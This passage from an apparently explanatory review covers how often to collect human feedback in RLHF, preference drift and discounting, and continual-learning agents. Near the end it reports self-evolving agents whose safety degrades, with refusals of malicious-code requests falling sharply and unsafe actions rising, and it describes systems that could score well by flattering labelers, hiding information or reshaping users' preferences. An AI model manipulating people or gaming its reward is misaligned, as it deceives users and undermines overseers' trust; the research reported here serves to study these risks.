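Ibarz and colleagues also tested schedules of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, down from the full 6,800. They reduced the initial batch and the later labels in proportion, so the amount of feedback changed but its timing did not. At their estimate of 750 labels an hour, the full schedule takes about nine hours of human work and the smallest takes about an hour and a half.

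The table gives approximate game scores for agents that learned without expert demonstrations. The last two columns come from Christiano and colleagues, who used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Game | Ibarz and colleagues, 6,800 labels | 3,400 labels | Christiano and colleagues, 5,500 labels | 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
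| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Halving the labels lowered the score in three games, raised it in two and made no difference in Pong. In Q*bert, fewer labels went with a higher score in one study and a much lower score in the other. Each result averages only three runs, so some of these differences are probably noise.

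The pattern was clearer when the agents also had demonstrations, with extra feedback improving play in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert, the games in which demonstrations helped most. Even so, agents trained on the smallest label schedule beat pure imitation of the expert in six of the nine games. In Q*bert, 1,133 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. The number of labels a policy needs therefore depends heavily on what it can learn from other sources.

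How often to collect feedback also depends on who provides the labels. In Pong, agents needed very few synthetic labels but improved significantly when they received more human labels, plausibly because people make labeling errors. A label budget that is sufficient with synthetic labels may therefore be too small with human labels.

### Weekly batches

Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers new policies about once a week for roughly five weeks and collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. They wanted more comparisons between very good responses, which were rare in their earlier data.

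Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which could make each batch of feedback less varied than the last. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by letting crowdworkers talk, during the same period, to policies from different weeks and different points in training.

Meta collected feedback weekly on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, which it released in 2023. Over 14 weekly batches, annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons, each time writing a prompt and choosing between responses from two versions of the model. Meta's researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it has not been trained on the kind of responses the newest policy produces, so they collected comparisons from the latest models before each new round of tuning. They trained five main versions of the model during this period, so they collected labels more often than they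 updated the policy.

The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 because Meta brought in more annotators and they became more efficient. The first seven batches contained 20% of the labels, whereas both declining schedules would have put about 75% in the first half. Meta did not present this pattern as the best way to divide a fixed budget.

As the model improved, annotators found its responses harder to tell apart. Over the 14 batches, they rated the chosen response "significantly better" in a smaller share of pairs, and the share they rated "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose sharply. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choices on 80.7% of the significantly different pairs in its helpfulness test set but on only 54.7% of the closest ones, barely more than chance.

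Close comparisons can also teach a reward model less. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measure the value of a comparison by its Fisher information, which describes how precisely it helps to estimate the reward model's parameters. Suppose a reward model has one unknown weight, whose true value is 1, and two responses differ by $\Delta$ in the trait that this weight multiplies. If $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that people choose the better response, the information is

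$$\Delta^2\, p(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the choice is most uncertain, while $\Delta^2$ grows as the responses become more different. Their product peaks when $\Delta$ is about 2.4 and people choose the better response 92% of the time. When $\Delta$ is 0.5, people choose it 62% of the time and the comparison provides only 13% as much information, so learning the weight equally well would take seven or eight times as many labels.

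This is an argument for collecting more labels late in training, when good responses are close together. The argument for collecting fewer as training goes on is that the policy changes most at the beginning. Which effect matters more probably depends on the task. Neither weekly project tested this or compared weekly labeling with another interval. Bai and colleagues' controlled comparison favored data from successive policies, but monthly batches would also have provided such data.

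### A few large batches

Ziegler and colleagues came to prefer batches to nearly continuous labeling, partly for quality control and partly because their continuous system was hard to debug. It collected labels, retrained the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, so a bug in any part broke the whole process. The researchers often switched back to offline training to find a problem, so that the other parts wouldn't keep changing while they debugged one. In support of batches, they also cite a 2016 dialogue study in which continuous and batched training performed similarly in simulation.

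Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, give a theoretical reason why a limited number of batches can be enough. They use a preference model that predicts which of two responses will win, so it can represent circular preferences, unlike a reward model that scores each response separately. In each round, their algorithm fits this model to all past comparisons and computes a policy that, according to the model, does as well as possible against any opponent. It then chooses a second policy to produce responses whose comparison with the first policy's would be most uncertain. A judge compares $m$ pairs, each with one response from each policy.

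The theorem sets the number of rounds, $T$, and the batch size as follows:

$$T \ge 2d, \qquad m = \frac{18\,T}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2T|\mathcal{P}|}{\delta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall from the best possible policy, $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of candidate preference models, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The eluder coefficient, $d$, limits how much a model that fits all the earlier data can keep making errors on new responses. It can grow slowly with $T$, so the theorem uses the smallest $T$ that satisfies the condition.

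For each round, the proof divides the preference model's possible error on the new pairs by its error on the old ones. The squares of these ratios, each capped at 1, add up to at most $d$ over all the rounds. With at least $2d$ rounds, the average square is at most one half, so at least one round has a square that small. Large batches keep the error on the old pairs small, so in that round the error on the new pairs is small too.

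The number of rounds therefore depends mainly on how complex people's preferences are, while the batch size depends mainly on how much accuracy developers want. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires batches four times as large but, apart from logarithmic factors, doesn't increase the number of rounds. With ten rounds, a million candidate models, $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 0.05, each batch would contain about 360,000 comparisons. If the KL penalty is negligible, the resulting policy would win at least 40% of comparisons against any other policy.

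These figures are too conservative for planning. The theorem also assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right, so it doesn't cover misspecification. Its guarantee applies to at least one of the $T$ policies, not necessarily the last, and developers need further comparisons to find out which. The eluder coefficient is hard to calculate for a large neural network, so developers can't use the theorem to decide whether they need three rounds or thirty.

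Ye and colleagues tested a practical version with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a preference model as the judge. After three rounds, their policy won 78% of comparisons against one trained with offline IPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, its win rate was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for offline IPO. They did not try other numbers of rounds, so the experiment supports collecting feedback iteratively but does not show how often to do it.

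Gao and colleagues estimate, but have not tested, that $k$ rounds with fresh labels add $\beta d_{\mathrm{KL}} \log k$ to the gold score, where $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Developers who value the cost of one round at $c$ points of gold score get the highest net benefit from $k = \beta d_{\mathrm{KL}}/c$ rounds. With $\beta$ at 0.2 and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ at 4.5, as in the earlier illustration, the best number of rounds is three if $c$ is 0.3 and nine if $c$ is 0.1. Wolf and colleagues found that gains were small after the third round, which is also consistent with diminishing returns.

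### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also get more from each batch by choosing the pairs carefully. In active learning, they generate a large pool of unlabeled pairs, use the current reward model to select a few, ask people to label those, and retrain the model before selecting more. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

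A simple rule is to collect feedback on pairs of responses for which the reward model predicts a nearly even split in people's preferences. But the two responses may be almost identical, and then people's choice between them provides little information. Pairs with the largest predicted difference can also provide little, because the reward model already predicts the choice with near certainty.

Rules based on D-optimality choose a batch as a whole. They add up the information from each pair in a matrix and select the batch whose matrix has the largest determinant. Suppose responses differ in detail and politeness. If every pair in a batch differs only in detail, the determinant is zero because the batch contains no information about politeness. Adding a pair that differs in politeness makes the determinant positive. Shen and colleagues applied two such rules to the final layer of the reward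 model, and these rules performed best and most consistently across their tests.

Active learning gives developers a reason to prefer smaller batches. It uses the reward model's current predictions to choose which examples to label, so using the whole labeling budget on one large batch means choosing every example before any of the new labels can correct those predictions. But each additional batch requires another round of retraining and waiting, which limits how small batches should be.

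Selection can also fail if the reward model's uncertainty is a poor guide. Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which three reward models disagreed, and in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that the same approach was no better than random selection and slowed the reward model's updates.

### Using AI judges to stretch human labels

Some developers now use human labels mainly to guide and check other models' judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a two-stage pipeline for building reward models. In the first stage, people label a "gold" set of comparisons under a strict protocol, and language models use these labels as guidance to produce a larger "silver" set. The developers train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set. When it ranks a gold pair wrongly, the pipeline looks for similar pairs in an unverified pool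 and has language models label them.

The second stage uses no further human supervision. Two reward models, one from the first stage and one trained only on human-verified comparisons, together select a much larger dataset by keeping labels consistent with their predictions.

This pipeline directs new labels to the reward model's known mistakes, which should make each human judgment more useful. But the gold set can reveal mistakes only on the kinds of responses it contains. If developers then train a policy against the finished reward model, the policy may write responses that neither the gold set nor the pool covers. The second stage could also preserve any error that the two reward models share.

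It's unclear how common this division of labor is. The makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how much human feedback they still collect, or how much of it they have replaced with AI judges and written rubrics (lists of grading criteria).

### Labeling when something changes

Developers who follow a fixed calendar schedule may collect labels too early or too late. They could instead collect them when KL divergence, the reward model's uncertainty or its error rate on fresh responses crosses a threshold.

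Some evidence suggests that labels can be replaced too early. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained language models on records of their own behavior and tested whether to update those records as the models changed. Updating them added 25% to 60% to the training time without improving quality, because the models' responses had barely changed after about 250 steps. The labels in this experiment were the models' own answers, not human judgments, but the same reasoning applies to human labels. Collecting new human comparisons gains little if the policy still writes the same responses.

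The theory section's example shows how the possible triggers differ. The true reward peaks at $a = 2$, and the reward model is a straight line fitted near $a = 1$. The last column assumes that people make no mistakes when comparing the current policy's responses.

| Policy's mean $a$ | True reward at the mean | KL divergence (nats) | Reward-model accuracy on fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 99.8% |
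| 1.5 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 1.75 | 3.94 | 1.1 | 76% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.2% |

A KL trigger set at 1 nat would work well here, but only by luck. If the peak were at 1.25, the same trigger would fire long after quality had begun to fall.

Straight-line reward models with enough labels near $a = 1$ all learn the same slope, so a trigger based on disagreement between them would never fire. Such a trigger detects a shortage of data better than it detects misspecification.

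Accuracy on fresh pairs gives the clearest warning in the example, falling to 76% shortly before the peak. But measuring it takes human labels. A margin of error of 3 percentage points requires about 900 comparisons per check, so ten checks would use about 9,000 labels. Frequent checks also increase the risk of false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of at least one.

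Developers can recover some of this cost by training on the comparisons after using them as a test. Ziegler and colleagues did something similar when they collected comparisons between the current and starting policies at a constant rate to track progress, then added them to the reward model's training data. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. Both projects collected labels on a fixed schedule, but they could have used these comparisons to trigger new collection instead.

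A reward model's accuracy can fall even when the model hasn't become worse. Bai and colleagues' reward model was less accurate on newer policies' responses partly because good responses are harder to tell apart. To allow for this, developers could have several people judge some of the same pairs of responses. If people's agreement falls as much as the reward model's accuracy, the pairs have probably become harder. If only the reward model's accuracy falls, the model probably needs new labels.

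None of these studies compares a triggered schedule with a fixed one that uses the same number of labels, so the case for triggers is mostly theoretical. A sensible compromise might be to use KL divergence, which takes very little compute, to decide when to run a small accuracy check on the reward model. Developers would then collect a full batch of labels only if the reward model fails the check.

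### Cost, consistency and delay

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because labeling already cost about as much as training, they saw little benefit in reducing the number of labels much further. Each label took a few seconds, but comparing long written answers takes longer. If each comparison in Meta's largest weekly batch took two minutes, the batch would require about 8,300 hours, or a week of full-time work for roughly 200 people. A regular schedule has a practical advantage over collecting feedback whenever a threshold is crossed, because a company can't easily assemble that many people on short notice.

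More frequent labeling also gives labeling standards more chances to change. When choosing between four responses, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers on 38% of choices for cheerful writing and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts.

Developers usually assume that such disagreements are random and average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines the possibility that changes in the labelers' state shift their answers. If many labelers were tired on the same day, for example, they might all favor shorter responses, and collecting more labels that day would not correct the bias.

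Suppose people choose the detailed response 73% of the time on average, but the rate in each labeling session typically differs from that average by 3 percentage points. With 10,000 labels from one session, random variation in individual choices adds an error of 0.4 points to the estimated average, so the total error is still about 3 points. If the same 10,000 labels come from ten sessions with independent shifts, the total error falls to about 1 point. This favors spreading labels over time. Judging a new policy by one session's labels alone is also risky, because a change in the labelers could look like a change in the policy.

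Labelers' beliefs about the policy can also affect their feedback. Someone judging an unfinished task may approve of a risky shortcut if they think the policy is skilled enough to complete it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that showing labelers a single video beforehand significantly changed their preferences. It recommends showing them examples of the current policy's behavior between rounds, so that their beliefs match what it can do now. The examples must be representative, because showing only the policy's best or worst behavior would manipulate the labels.

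If an agent keeps training while people label its behavior, the labels can be out of date when they arrive. When Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators, labels arrived about every six hours, and the agent trained for another 1.2 million steps in that time. In most games, these agents still performed about as well as agents that received synthetic labels immediately, so the delay was probably not very harmful. If an agent changed faster, the same delay could leave its labels much more out of date. Developers can avoid this problem by pausing training while people label each batch, but the project then takes longer.

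## When people's preferences or tasks change

A reward model can become outdated even if the policy stops changing. The system's users may change their minds, different people may start using it, or the facts and tasks may change. In all three cases, new labels conflict with old ones, but each needs a different fix.

If people who once liked a chatbot's long, friendly answers grow tired of them, their old comparisons no longer describe what they want, and developers should rely more on recent ones. But if a chatbot learned from American labelers and then launches in Japan, the old comparisons still describe what American users want, and discounting them because of their age would make the chatbot worse for those users. Developers would do better to learn which preferences belong to which group.

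In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a real estate agent who relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and repeated it to her colleagues, one of whom told her that the policy was no longer in force. The correction changed what she knew about the policy, but she wanted an accurate answer both before and after it. A reward model that favored the old account would be wrong only about that policy, and a few new labels or access to current information could correct it.

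### How much do preferences change over months?

Very little research measures this directly. The largest study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors to the site compared answers from two anonymous models and could choose one, call a tie or say both were bad. The researchers kept only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, so a change in the votes on a pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

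For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared among repeat voters, whom they tracked by network address.

People's choices between the two answers were more stable. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of votes that chose one answer over the other showed no trend (0.00 points a month). A rise in standards that applies equally to both responses cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model trained on comparisons could keep ranking responses correctly while people became less satisfied with all of them. A model trained to predict whether people find an answer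 acceptable would come to overestimate how often they do.

The study is weaker evidence that particular preferences stayed the same. People might have come to care more about accuracy and less about friendliness without changing how often the stronger model won. In 2023, the stronger model's share also fell by as much as 9.4 points, though this estimate is based on few votes and a small set of early models.

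Over shorter periods, people sometimes contradict their earlier choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with some pairs repeated. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

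Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should ignore the change, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

People may also judge an answer differently once they have used it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had eight people rate chatbot answers immediately and then again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. They collected 71 pairs of ratings, on average about 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. The evidence is weak, since trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). But if the pattern holds, an immediate rating can be a poor guide to a user's considered opinion even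 before their preferences drift over the long term.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO to preferences that change over time. Their method, non-stationary DPO, requires a date for each comparison and gives older comparisons less weight. If comparison $i$ dates from period $t_i$ and the current period is $T$, the loss is

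$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \sum_i -\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss with each comparison weighted by $\gamma^{T-t_i-1}$. The newest comparisons, from period $T-1$, have a weight of 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a comparison 20 periods older has a weight of $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, and one 60 periods older has a weight of about 5%. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

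Son and colleagues bound the regret of the resulting policy, judged by people's current preferences. Let $d$ be the number of parameters, $n$ the number of comparisons and $B_T$ a limit on how far the best parameters move in total over the $T$ periods. If developers set

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \text{regret} = \tilde{O}\!\left(d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\right)$$

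where $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. More drift calls for a smaller $\gamma$. If the total drift is fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard results for stable preferences require only four times as many. If preferences keep drifting at a constant speed, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound gets worse as developers collect more data.

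The theorem assumes a policy whose scores for responses are linear in a fixed set of features. It also assumes that the features and parameters are bounded, that the starting policy's responses vary in every feature direction, and that every period supplies a similar number of labels. Developers must know $B_T$ in advance. Fine-tuning a whole language model violates the linearity condition, and developers rarely know how much preferences have drifted, so the formula for $\gamma$ is only a rough guide.

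### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on three datasets, each with 100 time periods and artificial drift. They measured how often the policy's implicit score was higher for the response that people, or the reward model used in their place, would prefer at the end.

| Data | How preferences changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on global issues | Gradually, from US survey opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% accuracy with discounting, about 55% with ordinary DPO |
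| Chatbot answers (UltraFeedback) | Suddenly, when a different reward model took over the labeling | Large gains when the change was recent and reversed most labels |
| Conversations about harmful requests | From a helpfulness score to a safety score, suddenly or gradually | Gains of more than 10 points with gradual change |

The largest gains, about 20 points, came when nearly all labels reversed shortly before the end, so ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences. On the chatbot data, the two methods performed about equally when 70% or fewer of the labels changed, and real drift may be much milder than that. Adding the time period to each prompt, so that the policy could learn the trend itself, did not help much.

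For the conversations about harmful requests, the researchers also used the date of the change to choose $\gamma$ (a change at period 80, for example, gave 0.77), but developers usually would not know this date. The tests also measured only how well the policies classified pairs, which earlier experiments found to be a poor predictor of how well a policy writes. The results show that discounting can recover recent preferences from mixed data, but they don't establish whether users would prefer the responses.

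### What discounting costs when preferences are stable

Discounting reduces the error from outdated labels but increases the error from having too few. Suppose labelers compare a detailed answer with a brief one ten times in each of 100 periods. In one scenario, 73% prefer the detailed answer for the first 80 periods and 50% do after that. In the other, 73% prefer it throughout.

| $\gamma$ | Estimated current share after the change (true value 50%) | Standard error if nothing changed |
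|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 1.4 points |
| 0.95 | 58% | 2.3 points |
| 0.9 | 53% | 3.2 points |
| 0.7 | 50% | 5.9 points |

When $\gamma$ is 0.95 and preferences are stable, the 1,000 comparisons are only as informative as 385 equally weighted ones. The loss could matter most for rare topics. If labelers last compared answers about a certain medicine 60 periods ago, those comparisons would have almost no influence, even if they were still correct.

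In practice the harm may be small. When Son and colleagues used data without drift, their method matched ordinary DPO. In a simulation with only eight parameters, its final accuracy was similar for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.9. But a policy with few parameters, or a test on common kinds of prompts, would not reveal much about whether rare topics are forgotten.

Discounting old comparisons makes sense when their answers have changed, not just because the policy has changed. This is compatible with the finding that pooling all rounds of data worked best in iterated RLHF, because the simulated judge's standards never changed in that experiment.

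Developers can check which situation they are in by having current labelers rejudge a fixed set of old pairs. If the answers match, developers can pool the old and new data. If not, they can discount or relabel the kinds of comparisons that changed. A few hundred judgments in each period would usually be enough to detect a fall from 73% to 60% on one kind of pair.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea on Chatbot Arena. They used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher people became each month, then subtracted this from the votes on the model they were studying. Across 18 models, this reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They note that a fixed set of prompts and answers would be an even stricter reference, because the prompts could not change either.

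Some learned behavior may be worth preserving even as preferences change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes a training objective that penalizes departures from behavior developers have already validated. This could preserve refusals of dangerous requests, for example, but a strong penalty would also slow the model's adaptation to real changes in what people want.

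### Reward models on unfamiliar and later data

Besides accuracy, developers can test a reward model's calibration, which is how closely its predicted probabilities match people's actual choices. If the model gives many responses an 80% chance of being chosen, people should choose about 80% of them. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines the expected calibration error as the average gap between the predicted and actual rates.

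When preferences change moderately, a reward model's accuracy can still look acceptable while its poor calibration makes the policy much too extreme. Suppose a reward model learned that 73% of people prefer detailed answers, and the true share falls to 60%. The model still scores the more popular answer higher, but by 1 when the correct gap is 0.41. With a KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the detailed answer by about 22,000 instead of about 58.

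Calibration varies widely among reward models on the standard benchmark RewardBench. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares two models with 32 billion parameters and reports 69.6% accuracy and 26.7% calibration error for a baseline, against 90.9% accuracy and 5.2% calibration error for its best model. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate on a newer version of the benchmark, but the link is imperfect, so developers need to check both. Because these results come from fixed test sets, they don't show how accuracy or calibration changes as data ages.

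Tests on unfamiliar data separate changes in prompts from changes in responses, which *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls prompt shift and response shift. Prompt shift occurs when developers train a reward model on one subject and use it on another, even if the same policy writes all the responses.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on one, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate. Another dataset covered the test comparisons better by the paper's measure, but its training pairs differed less in reward, so good coverage alone was not enough. A reward model supplied the test labels, so the experiment measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

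Harder tasks can also undo calibration. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. The models consistently overestimated the chance that a partial solution would succeed, especially when a weaker model was writing it. Existing recalibration methods performed poorly on unfamiliar problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Checking calibration on old tasks may therefore give little assurance about new ones.

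New users with unfamiliar preferences cause similar problems. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), models that inferred a person's preferences from a few of their choices worked well for familiar kinds of preferences but much worse for new ones. When the models also received the time each person took to choose, they were almost as accurate on new preferences as on familiar ones. Response time can show how close a decision was, which the choice alone does not show. Most of this evidence comes from synthetic data and small models.

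In a rare test on later human choices, Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on that person's later sessions. For the 153 participants whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable, errors increased significantly with time for three of the four training sessions. When they tested models on held-out answers from the same period, this group's error rate was 16 points higher than that of the most stable participants. Much of the error therefore came from inconsistency present from the start, not from drift after training. None of these studies trained a reward model on one year's human choices and tested it on the next year's.

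### When the system changes what people want

In the cases so far, preferences have changed for reasons outside the system. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider what happens when the system's own actions change them. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first exposure has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100.

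If each action is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three exposures earn a total reward of 100 and ten earn 800. With more than two steps, the best policy is always to expose him, although he would have objected at the start. The same can happen if developers keep updating a reward model to match people's latest preferences and train a policy to maximize its total reward across those updates. The policy can then score well by making people easier to please.

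Training on single answers removes the reward for such long plans, but not every incentive to influence people. In standard RLHF, labelers judge a response after reading it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring everything by a person's final preferences. Under that rule, exposing Bob is the best choice even if the system acts only once, because Bob does the scoring after he has been converted. A response could similarly score higher by flattering the labeler or hiding information.

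Keeping the original reward model causes a different problem, called lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers first measure his preferences, the policy that scores best under that model keeps him one, even if he later starts to have doubts. Periodic retraining might not help, because Bob could say he wants more of the same each time developers ask.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, each with a serious cost.

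| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can favor making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences |
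| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | May permit little useful action |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Less capable, and can still favor clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Designers must decide what people should want |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise | May permit only inaction |

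ParetoUD allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing, because his original self rejects any exposure. The rule avoids harm by each version's standards, but the more those versions disagree, the less the system can do. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no objective that works well in every setting.

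Their examples are deliberately simple, but a randomized trial shows that an AI system's behavior can change how people feel about it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

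In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at ending the conversations grew faster among people using the relationship-seeking versions, though users did not find these versions more helpful. Labels from first conversations would overstate how much people keep enjoying relationship-seeking behavior. Newer labels would correct this if developers asked how engaging the conversation was, but might favor the behavior even more if developers asked whether people wanted to continue. The researchers fixed how each version behaved, so the trial does not show whether training on users' ratings would produce such behavior.

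To find out how much of a change in preferences the system caused, developers need to know how preferences would have changed without it. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later. Developers could similarly ask regular users and people with little exposure to judge the same fixed pairs. A growing difference between randomly assigned groups would indicate influence, but not whether it was harmful, since a tutoring system that led students to prefer harder problems would also produce a difference.

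## Systems that keep learning after release

Some continual-learning agents get no new human judgments and learn only from their own attempts at tasks. Other systems learn from their users, whose ratings and behavior supply far more feedback than paid labelers could. Researchers and companies have found harmful changes in both kinds of system, so a lack of fresh feedback can't be the only cause.

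### Agents that train on their own solutions

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) uses the term misevolution for cases where an agent's own learning changes it in unintended and harmful ways. The paper studies agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows to complete a task).

One of the methods they tested, Absolute-Zero, changes a model's weights. The model invents programming problems and solves them, and a program checks the answers by running the code. The model earns rewards for correct solutions and for inventing problems it can learn from. The researchers compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. The first three columns give the percentage of harmful requests each model handled safely, and the last gives the percentage of requests for malicious code it refused.

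| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

The same training made the models more capable. For example, the smaller coding model's score on the mathematics test MATH500 rose from 54.0 to 72.6. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a drop of four or five points in one model could be due to chance. But every model became less safe on every test, and SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests.

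SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, also updates its weights by practicing on tasks that another model generates to suit its current ability. On 140 tasks from the safety benchmark RiOSWorld, its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On tasks involving phishing websites, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

To find out why self-training had this effect, Shao and colleagues inspected the problems and solutions the smaller coding model had generated, and found nothing harmful. They then trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate the correct solutions, without reward. Its safe rate on HarmBench was 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning and 70.5% before either kind of training.

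Imitation alone did more damage than reinforcement learning, so the decline doesn't require a faulty reward. The researchers suggest that optimization pressure may be the main cause, but the decline looks more like ordinary forgetting, in which training on a narrow task weakens behavior it doesn't exercise. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in the same way.

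### Memories that make agents less likely to refuse

Other agents keep their weights fixed but save notes about past tasks and add the most relevant ones to the prompt for a new task. Shao and colleagues ran the programming agent SE-Agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, through three rounds of learning on 50 software problems. With the resulting notes in its prompt, it solved 60% of the problems, up from 46%. But its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

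*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories of harmless tasks alone can cause such a decline. Seven language models worked on harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. One memory system, Agent Workflow Memory, extracted routines from completed tasks in advance and then stayed fixed. Another, ReasoningBank, kept adding lessons as the agent worked, based on the agent's own assessment of its successes and failures.

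With the fixed memory, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the agent carries out) rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, which contains 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

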